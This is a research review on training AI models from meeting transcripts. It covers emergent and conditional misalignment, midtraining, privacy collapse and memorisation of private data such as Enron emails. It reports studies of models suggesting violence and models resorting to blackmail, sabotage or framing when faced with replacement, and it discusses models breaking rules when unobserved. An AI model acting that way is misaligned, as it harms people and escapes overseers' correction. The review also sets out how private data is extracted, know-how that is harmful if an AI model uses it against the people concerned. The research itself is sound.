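Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI. The difference also persisted after assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

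But a two-option question mainly measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, rather than how the model itself acts. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after assistant training than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models just copy their training text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test from March 2026. The company midtrained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the two-option questions, the good and bad documents still shifted answers in the expected directions, but by less. In more realistic conversations, models trained on the good documents mostly scored about the same as those trained on the bad ones. When the models acted as agents, neither kind differed on average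 from a model trained without the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the test doesn't show how the two would combine.

These results apply to meetings only indirectly, because the documents described AI, while transcripts mostly show people. A model might learn that salespeople exaggerate without concluding that an AI assistant should. Models may make this distinction less as AI agents start attending meetings. If OpenAI's agents stand in for senior leaders, as Haber reported, the company's transcripts already contain examples of how an AI behaves at work.

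### How narrow bad examples spread

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted. One suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

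Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model's behavior depends on the apparent intent behind the assistant's answers as well as on their content. If they are right, a transcript of Ben's team skipping a test because the change is trivial would affect a model differently from one of the team hiding the skipped test from a client.

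Later work found the effect less common than the original figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original researchers chose the questions behind the 20% figure because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

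Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would help, because the model they followed kept getting better at the coding task after the misalignment appeared.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, seemed to cure a misaligned model with just 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could behave badly in different ways. Training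 on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers cause the misalignment.

### Why ordinary office talk is different

Every answer in the insecure-code dataset was bad, whereas most office talk is about schedules, budgets and who will send the file. Bad examples may still do harm when mixed with many ordinary ones. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a way to test this, which is to mix misleading medical answers into ordinary instruction data and then measure the model's honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in experiments of this kind, models became substantially less honest when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad.

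Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting bad training data can also hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they told it to format its answers like code, 22% were misaligned. They trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. By analogy, a model trained on meetings might pass general safety tests and still help conceal something when a request looks like one of the conversations it learned from, though nobody seems to have tested this.

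Which speaker misbehaves also matters. In these datasets it is always the assistant, and the developer trains the model only on the assistant's answers. A model trained on a whole transcript instead learns every speaker's lines, with no sign of which speaker it should act like.

Some evidence suggests that the form of training text affects what a model learns, as well as the content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked in four open models for patterns of activity that make the models misaligned when strengthened. Of a million web documents, many of those that activated these patterns most were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had turned it into instructions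 and responses. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the response format or the model's phrasing plays an important part, but they can't say which.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found a different effect when models were fine-tuned on people's flawed code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The models that gave more misaligned answers also tended to be more incoherent, and the training didn't strongly activate the "toxic persona" pattern linked to emergent misalignment. The models may have been getting worse in general instead of adopting a bad character.

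This is reassuring about raw transcripts, but not about everything developers make from them. Dialpad had GPT-4o-mini turn its transcripts into questions and answers, which is close to the format that caused problems in Vetter and colleagues' work. But Dialpad's examples asked about the conversations and didn't tell the model to act like the people in them. A developer who extracted a successful salesperson's replies and trained an assistant to write them would run a greater risk, especially if some of those replies misled customers.

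### Private facts in the wrong setting

A model can also learn bad habits from examples in which nobody does anything wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on who shares the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms they share it. If Ben tells Maya about a medical appointment so that she can move a meeting, she may tell the team that he is away on Tuesday, but she shouldn't tell a client why. A rule that classed the appointment only as public or private would miss this difference.

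*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, January 2026) found that harmless-looking training can damage a model's grasp of such norms. The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative, and in the other it asked permission first. Neither violated anyone's privacy, because the user had given the assistant access for this purpose. The researchers fine-tuned copies of several models on one type of response or the other, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model has to decide whether it may share something.

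Among models trained to use information without asking, accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to its level before training. Among those trained to ask, it fell by less than 1.5%. The models trained not to ask also did about 15% worse on a separate test of whether models kept facts from one conversation out of unrelated ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on other kinds of data:

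| Training data | Change in accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Change in accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| The same, with financial details as well | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems caused no measurable damage, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the problem. Standard tests did not reveal it. After training on emotional conversations or customer support, the models' scores on a safety test changed by at most 2%, and their scores on common-sense questions stayed the same or improved.

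The models disclosed facts from the situation they were given, which is a different failure from repeating training data word for word. These results may be the closest available evidence about office assistants, although an AI wrote the office examples and the models are now old. In a meeting, colleagues openly discuss customers, budgets and each other's absences because everyone present is allowed to hear about them. A model could learn from this that it is allowed to use any information it can access.

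Training on a manager's one-to-one meetings with staff could do more damage than training on daily progress reports. Goel and colleagues found that the most damaging examples in their data were long personal conversations in which the assistant responded with empathy, while detached, practical exchanges had the opposite effect.

The researchers also gave models up to 256 examples of the office assistant using information without asking, this time in the prompt instead of through training. This caused no significant drop in privacy. Letting an assistant look up old meetings may therefore be safer in this respect than training it on them, though an assistant with access to more documents also has more private information it could reveal.

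### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a more encouraging example of a model learning from people who disagree. Their Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), each participant first writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.

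The system uses the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. This voting rule compares the statements in pairs, and if one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms, and the system uses these to produce a revised statement.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, and that groups ended up less divided. The first drafts represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised statements gave minority views extra weight.

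The model that predicted people's rankings was trained on earlier participants' rankings, which provided a standard that raw transcripts lack. If Ben and Carla had each privately ranked several possible launch plans, a developer could train a model to draft plans that people accept, rather than just imitate whatever the two said last.

Ratings of this kind are only as good as the group that gives them. Maya's whole team might endorse a statement that hid the missing test from the client, who has no vote. The Habermas Machine's participants were also members of the British public discussing social and political questions, with no manager among them who could affect their careers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that models trained on the responses that biased users preferred became less honest, even though nobody had deliberately given them dishonest examples. A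 meeting assistant that learned only from managers' ratings could similarly learn to tell managers what they like to hear.

Critics have also questioned the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for statements people can agree on may work against the kind of discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing the training data and how to combine people's views already favours a particular idea of what deliberation is for. In a company, a statement that everyone can accept may be worse than a clear record of who objected.

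Later work has tried to make such systems practical for more people. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but the representatives would need to know what each person really wants, which transcripts often leave out.

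### What developers could do about bad examples

Developers could filter out the conversations that do most to weaken privacy. When Goel and colleagues removed the worst tenth of the emotional conversations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Mixing in examples of an assistant asking permission also helped, but when these made up half of the office data, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still fell by 65%, compared with 98% without them.

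Filtering meetings would be harder, because people who conceal something tend to keep it out of the record. A filter might also remove too much. If Carla suggests misleading a client and Ben talks her out of it, the exchange contains both a bad idea and a good reason to reject it. The documents that helped most in the experiment by Tice and colleagues often showed an AI considering a bad action before choosing a good one. A filter that deleted every meeting with a dishonest suggestion would remove the closest human equivalent of those documents.

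Developers could keep such exchanges in the training data and label the speaker and setting, for example by marking a line as coming from a sales manager under pressure to meet a target. No published test shows whether such labels stop a model from copying the conduct in meeting transcripts. The nearest evidence concerns inoculation prompting, in which a developer pairs examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable in that context. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that similar instructions, including ones with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. Labels on transcripts might likewise confine bad conduct to certain situations without removing it. That could be useful in a model meant to simulate a difficult sales manager, but it would be a poor safeguard for an assistant that works with such a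 manager.

A developer could also add criticism of the conduct shown, so that a transcript of Maya pressing Ben to skip the test came with an explanation of who might get hurt and what she should have done. Nobody seems to have tried this with meetings, but research at Anthropic suggests that explanations help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning the model on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate of bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

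Kutasov and colleagues got a further improvement by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. A commentary on a difficult meeting would be similar, since it also explains what somebody else should do. The results also depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, bad conduct rose to 19%. A developer who wanted to criticise meetings would need such principles too, because the meetings don't supply them.

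Models can also be trained on the explanations before the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents said the preferences came from a liking for affordable things, and the second's said they came from a liking for American things. After both copies were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

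The same method reduced misconduct by AI email agents that discovered their company might replace them, from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A developer could also train a model on text about why security tests matter before training it on transcripts of a team skipping one. But the transcripts could undo that training. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with the trading crews, a few conflicting examples undid most of what the model had learned from reading about the rules.

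Finally, developers could rely on the alignment training that they already give most assistants. This helps, but it may not reach everything the model has learned. After models were fine-tuned on insecure code, training them on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation made them look safe on the usual questions, but Dubiński and colleagues could still get misaligned answers with prompts that resembled code. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues more generally that alignment training can penalise only the violations that someone notices, so a model that breaks a rule when nobody will notice can score at least as well as one that always follows it. A meeting assistant might learn to record objections faithfully in minutes that people check and to soften them elsewhere.

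Kutasov and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, because their training improved behavior in situations quite unlike the training examples. But a model is always being observed during a test, so tests can't rule this out. Developers can at least test a model before and after it learns from meetings, and make the tests resemble those meetings, with a deadline, a senior person who wants a particular answer and a client who isn't in the room.

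## What models memorise from private records

Suppose Carla mentions in a meeting that a client, Northgate, would pay up to $2.1 million. A model trained on the transcript might later give that figure to a stranger who asks about Northgate. The figure would come from the model's weights, so the stranger would need no access to the company's records. Goel and colleagues measured a different failure, in which models disclosed facts from emails and files they had been given in context.

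Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what models memorise from private meetings. Most of the evidence comes from the Enron emails, mainly the phone numbers and email addresses in them, because researchers can check those exactly. A client's price limit or a colleague's illness is harder to test for, since a model can reveal it in many different words.

### What counts as memorisation

A model memorises a passage when its weights retain something specific to that passage, beyond the general patterns of language. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. How easily that happens depends on the probability the model gives to the passage s after a prompt,

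p(s | prompt) = p(s₁ | prompt) × p(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the passage's tokens.

A model can give a passage a high probability without having memorised it. Most models would finish "let's take that" with "offline" without having read the meeting transcript. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training, which it couldn't have seen. The model wrote the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence of memorisation.

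Counterfactual memorisation compares models instead of passages. One way to write it is

mem(x) = E[log p(x) | x in the training data] − E[log p(x) | x left out],

where E is the average over many training runs. If models trained on Carla's remark give it a probability of one in a hundred, and otherwise identical models give it one in a million, the difference is log 10,000, or about 9.2. This comes close to what people ordinarily mean by memorisation, but few developers can afford to train a large model many times to find out.

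How private the passage was matters too. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, use an older definition, k-eidetic memorisation. A model has k-eidetically memorised a string s if someone can extract s and

|{x ∈ X : s ⊂ x}| ≤ k,

which means that s occurs in at most k of the training documents X. "Thanks, everyone" might be in a million transcripts, so a model that repeats it harms nobody. Northgate's limit might be in one.

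A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. If it writes a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, counting a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. The model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found effectively no memorisation of another novel, *Killer Instinct*, so an average over many documents is a poor guide to any one of them.

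### Why meetings are exposed

Models memorise text far more readily when it is repeated in the training data. *Merlin* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from one copy to ten added about as much as going from ten to a hundred. In another experiment, removing exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

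That remedy works less well on company records. Carla's figure appears in the transcript, the notetaker's summary, Maya's follow-up email and the team's discussion the next week. No two of these passages are identical, so a filter that deletes only exact duplicates keeps all four. According to *Merlin*, a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so the four passages would count as about 3.4 copies. A summary that rewords the whole remark would probably count for less, although it would usually keep the client's name and the figure. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that studies which count only exact copies may attribute to them memorisation that near-duplicates caused.

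Repetition only partly explains memorisation. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes several experiments that still found memorisation when the training data had little or no exact duplication.

Memorisation also depends on the size of the surrounding dataset and when the text appears in training. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a password more easily when it appeared once in a smaller dataset than once in a larger one, and they could forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and was not repeated. Meeting transcripts would have the most influence in midtraining or fine-tuning, but memorisation is also more likely there because the datasets are small and come near the end of training.

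Larger models also memorise more. Al Sahili and colleagues gave models 50-token openings from The Pile, the public training set that includes the Enron emails, and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens. GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters completed 20% of the passages correctly, and GPT-J with 6 billion completed 71%. Each exact passage appeared only once in the training data, but the benchmark's designers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so these rates are much higher than for typical text.

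A model can be more likely to reproduce a memorised passage when the prompt includes more of the text that came before it. In *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), Llama 2 models without assistant training leaked more Enron addresses as the preceding text grew from 50 tokens to 200. The chat versions leaked much less, and longer prompts made little difference. A colleague who remembers most of a meeting could therefore extract more of its transcript from some models than a stranger.

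### What the Enron emails show

Researchers tested memorisation on Enron's emails years before ChatGPT came out. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained small models on the emails of individual employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers, and recovered some of those numbers. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested GPT-Neo on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. It left out Enron's own addresses because they combined first and last names in a regular pattern, so a model could produce them without having memorised them.

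Some early counts of leaked details were too high because researchers counted anything that looked like an email address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) repeated one such test, which had originally reported 245 addresses from a GPT-Neo model. In the repeat, the model produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real addresses from its training data.

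Their main experiment, from May 2026, covered seven models trained on The Pile. They checked every output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in the Enron part of the data. Some prompts showed only the layout of an email, with no names or text, while others began with words from a real training email. The table gives the average number of different real details in 5,000 outputs:

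| Model | Parameters | Addresses, layout only | Addresses, real opening words | Phone numbers, layout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 88 | 75 | 45 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 172 | 163 | 58 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 263 | 184 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 374 | 413 | 76 |

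The four Pythia models provide the best evidence on the effect of size because they share the same data and design. A ninefold increase in size, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, raised the number of real addresses recovered about fortyfold. Knowing some of the original text hardly helped recover addresses, but it more than doubled the number of phone numbers recovered from GPT-J.

Repetition had a large effect, but only above a certain level. The next table pools all the runs and gives the share of details that came out at least once:

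| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

An address in an email signature can easily appear 50 times, because every reply quotes it. People rarely read out their phone numbers in meetings, but they might well name a client or a troubled project 50 times in a quarter.

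The seven models are small and old, and the Enron emails made up only about a thousandth of their training data. Fine-tuning concentrates the private text much more. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two newer small models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails together with 2,000 emails that contained phone numbers. They varied how many times each of the 2,000 appeared, then gave the models the text before the number. The table shows how often each model completed the number correctly:

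| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The one-in-three chance of recovering a number from a single email may overstate the risk for text that has stayed private. Enron's emails have been online since 2003, so these numbers could have been in the models' pretraining data. A number that appears in only one of the 2,000 target emails could also appear in the signatures of several Enron emails outside that set.

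A newer study, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026), found much less leakage of details repeated only a few times. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. The models almost never leaked details that appeared once. The same version of Llama that Al Sahili and colleagues used leaked 16% of the details that appeared five times, compared with 74% in Al Sahili's study. It leaked 64% at ten copies and 95% at twenty. Noor and colleagues used a larger set of ordinary examples, which fits the finding from *Hubble*, but the texts and training settings also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap the larger set explains.

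The models also differed a lot. At ten copies, Gemma 2 reproduced 88% of the details. The newer Gemma 3 reproduced almost none at ten copies but 62% at 50. Some details might have been easier to memorise than others, so Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at each level of repetition. The share it reproduced rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 98% at 50.

Noor and colleagues tested whether three standard scores for detecting what a model has trained on could help a developer predict which details will leak. Two of the scores ranked a detail that leaked above one that didn't 69% of the time, and the third did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore pass a test of average memorisation while a few people's details remained easy to extract.

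It's unclear how these results extend to larger models. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 to 12 billion parameters revealed more personal details than smaller ones even before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number.

### Remembering or guessing

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) argues that much of models' apparent recall of personal information is guesswork. If a prompt contains a person's full name and the model completes their email address, it may only be applying a common address format to the name.

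They measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

c(s, prompt) = length of the longest run of characters that s shares with the prompt / length of s.

Suppose the prompt mentions Carla Reyes. Ignoring spaces, dots and everything after the @ sign, an address that begins "carlareyes" has a cue score of 1, because the prompt contains all of it. One that begins "creyes47" shares only "reyes", so it scores 5/8, or 0.63. Luo and colleagues then counted how often a model completed a detail correctly when its cue score was below some limit τ:

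HR(τ) = p(the model writes s | c(s, prompt) < τ).

The researchers tested three multilingual models on details from the models' public training data, in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The addresses it got right had an average cue score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers excluded every detail with a score of 0.5 or more, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. The models could also complete details they had never seen if the cues were strong enough, which is good evidence that they were guessing.

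The largest model still leaked some data when prompted for email addresses or phone numbers without a name, producing 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. But these were a tiny share of its output (the true-positive rate was about 0.3%), and the output included many general contact addresses that belong to no particular person.

Luo and colleagues are right that a correct answer alone doesn't show memorisation, and their criticism applies to some of the Enron results. Al Sahili and colleagues' prompts could have contained a similar number. Company phone numbers often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities for the rest. Even a model given only the layout of an email can produce a real address by combining a common name with Enron's usual pattern, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge.

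Guessing doesn't easily explain the effect of repetition, though. If a model only followed the pattern, there would be no obvious explanation for it producing addresses it had seen 50 times about 160 times as often as those it had seen once. Noor and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because they changed only the number of copies and kept the prompts and details the same. Luo and colleagues also studied only pretraining, and they note that later training can introduce other risks. Their results are therefore reassuring about details that appear only rarely on the web, but much less so about a company archive in a small fine-tuning dataset.

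The distinction matters for meetings because a model could reveal Carla's information in several ways. It might repeat her sentence about Northgate word for word. It might have learned the fact without the wording, and state that Northgate could go "a little over two million". Nearly all the tests above look for exact matches, so they would miss this. The model might also infer the limit from Northgate's public accounts without ever having been trained on the transcript.

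Models can infer a good deal about people from ordinary remarks. Makhlouf and colleagues gave models 525 artificial conversations and asked for details such as the speaker's age, location or occupation. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family. In one example, a mention of local snacks, traffic and a sports event the writer remembered from school was enough to suggest a country and an approximate age. If Ben says he has to leave by three for the school run, a model can infer that he probably has children, whether or not it trained on his meetings. Deleting his transcripts from the training data would prevent the model from memorising them, but it could still make that inference when given what he said.

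### How later training can increase leakage

A model may retain private details that it rarely outputs. Assistant training seems to make models output this information less often without removing it, which would explain why Llama 2's chat versions leaked less than the others. When Asante and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on mathematics or programming, leakage didn't consistently fall and sometimes rose.

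In August 2026, Zhang and Mireshghallah reported a larger effect in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They used reinforcement learning to train three assistants on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a little-known person's birthday is. The models earned a full reward for a correct answer and a small one for any other. None of the questions involved email addresses or other private details.

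Before and after this training, the researchers asked for the addresses of 200 Enron employees. They had removed addresses that followed obviously from the person's name, which deals with much of Luo and colleagues' objection. The table gives the number of employees whose exact address a model produced in at least one of ten attempts. It also gives the number of real Enron addresses the models listed when the prompt named nobody:

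| Model | Parameters | Named employees, before | Named employees, after | Nobody named, before | Nobody named, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

Practice at retrieving obscure facts most likely made the models better at retrieving everything they had memorised, including the addresses. A greater tendency to make things up doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers asked about 100 invented employees with invented addresses, the models never produced any of those addresses. When DeepSeek listed addresses with nobody named, 82% were real both before and after training. Its refusal rate didn't change either.

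The gains are somewhat overstated because Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model's recall at the point in training when it was highest. They also tested only one kind of private detail, from one famous company. Nobody knows whether practising office tasks in a simulated workplace would have the same effect as answering trivia. But the result still gives developers a reason for caution. If they train a model on meetings, find that it leaks little and then apply reinforcement learning, the earlier test no longer shows that the finished model is safe.

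### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a model's total capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random text contains no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. With N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of bits stored is

N S log₂ V − Σ [−log₂ p(x)],

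where the sum runs over all the sequences and each term is the number of bits still needed to write down x with the model's help. As the researchers added data, this number rose and then levelled off. The ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.51 for models that used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those that used 32-bit numbers.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A million hours of meetings, at about 10,500 tokens an hour, contain 10.5 billion tokens. If the model stored nothing else, it would have 2.7 bits for each token. Zhou and colleagues' midtrained model needed about 2.9 bits per token to predict public conversation (the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity, 7.62). A model that kept its knowledge of English elsewhere could therefore store nearly every word of the meetings.

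A real model must divide its capacity among everything it learns. If it also trained on 15 trillion tokens of web text, and every token got an equal share, the transcript of an hour-long meeting would get about 20 bits, which is less than the 33 bits needed to store a random ten-digit phone number.

Other studies suggest lower ceilings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for learned facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set of small models. The estimates change the averages as follows:

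| Bits per parameter | Capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model | Bits per token if it stored only the meetings | Bits per meeting hour with an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 gigabytes | 1.5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes | 0.6 | 4.5 |

On any of these figures, the model can't keep more than a trace of the average meeting, but training uses that capacity unevenly. The model can predict "thanks, everyone" from general patterns, without storing anything about the meeting in which Maya said it. Northgate's limit can't be predicted from anything else in the training data, so it starts with a high loss, which the model can reduce only by storing something about Northgate. Each new mention of the limit pushes the weights in the same direction.

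Secrets also take up very little room. Ten thousand phone numbers would use about a thousandth of one per cent of the 28.8 billion bits. Many developers fine-tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights, instead of the whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per parameter in one case. At that rate, even an adapter with 20 million parameters could hold over a million phone numbers.

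Morris and colleagues found that with enough training text and no duplicates, models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. This suggests a lower risk for a remark that someone makes once and nobody repeats. However, company archives contain a lot of repetition, and even a very low rate of exposure adds up over a large collection. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, three of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the training data appeared in the output. If a million hours of meetings contained a million secrets that people mentioned only once, the same rate would expose about 1,700 of them.

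## Methods for protecting the people in the transcripts

A developer can reduce these leaks by removing identifying details before training, or by limiting what the model learns from any one part of the data. However, removing identifying details often removes information that explains why people spoke as they did, and limiting what the model learns from any single meeting makes it harder for the model to learn from unusual ones.

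### Removing names and identifiers

De-identification software usually combines fixed patterns with a trained model. The system for phone transcripts in *One Size Fits All?* (2025) uses the patterns to find phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers, and the model to find names, organisations and places. It then replaces each one with a label such as NAME or PHONE.

Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, tested how well a detector of this kind works on conversation. They had a language model write 147 dialogues, including police reports and therapy sessions, and translate them into ten more languages. They then labelled 19 kinds of identifying detail and trained a detector to find them. Their score is

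F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged passages that really were identifying and R is the share of identifying passages that the detector flagged. On new English dialogues of the same kind, it scored 95 out of 100. On five real English phone calls between friends and relatives, it scored 85, and a version trained on speech-recognised dialogues scored 81. If P and R are equal, a score of 85 means missing about one detail in seven. The score also counts a partly masked name as a success.

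Software that detects names is likely to miss at least one mention of a person who comes up often. If Carla's name appears 20 times and the software has an independent 85% chance of detecting it each time, the chance of it finding all 20 is about 4%. A developer can find more of the mentions by searching the whole archive for any name the software detects once, but this search can miss some if speech recognition has spelled the name several ways.

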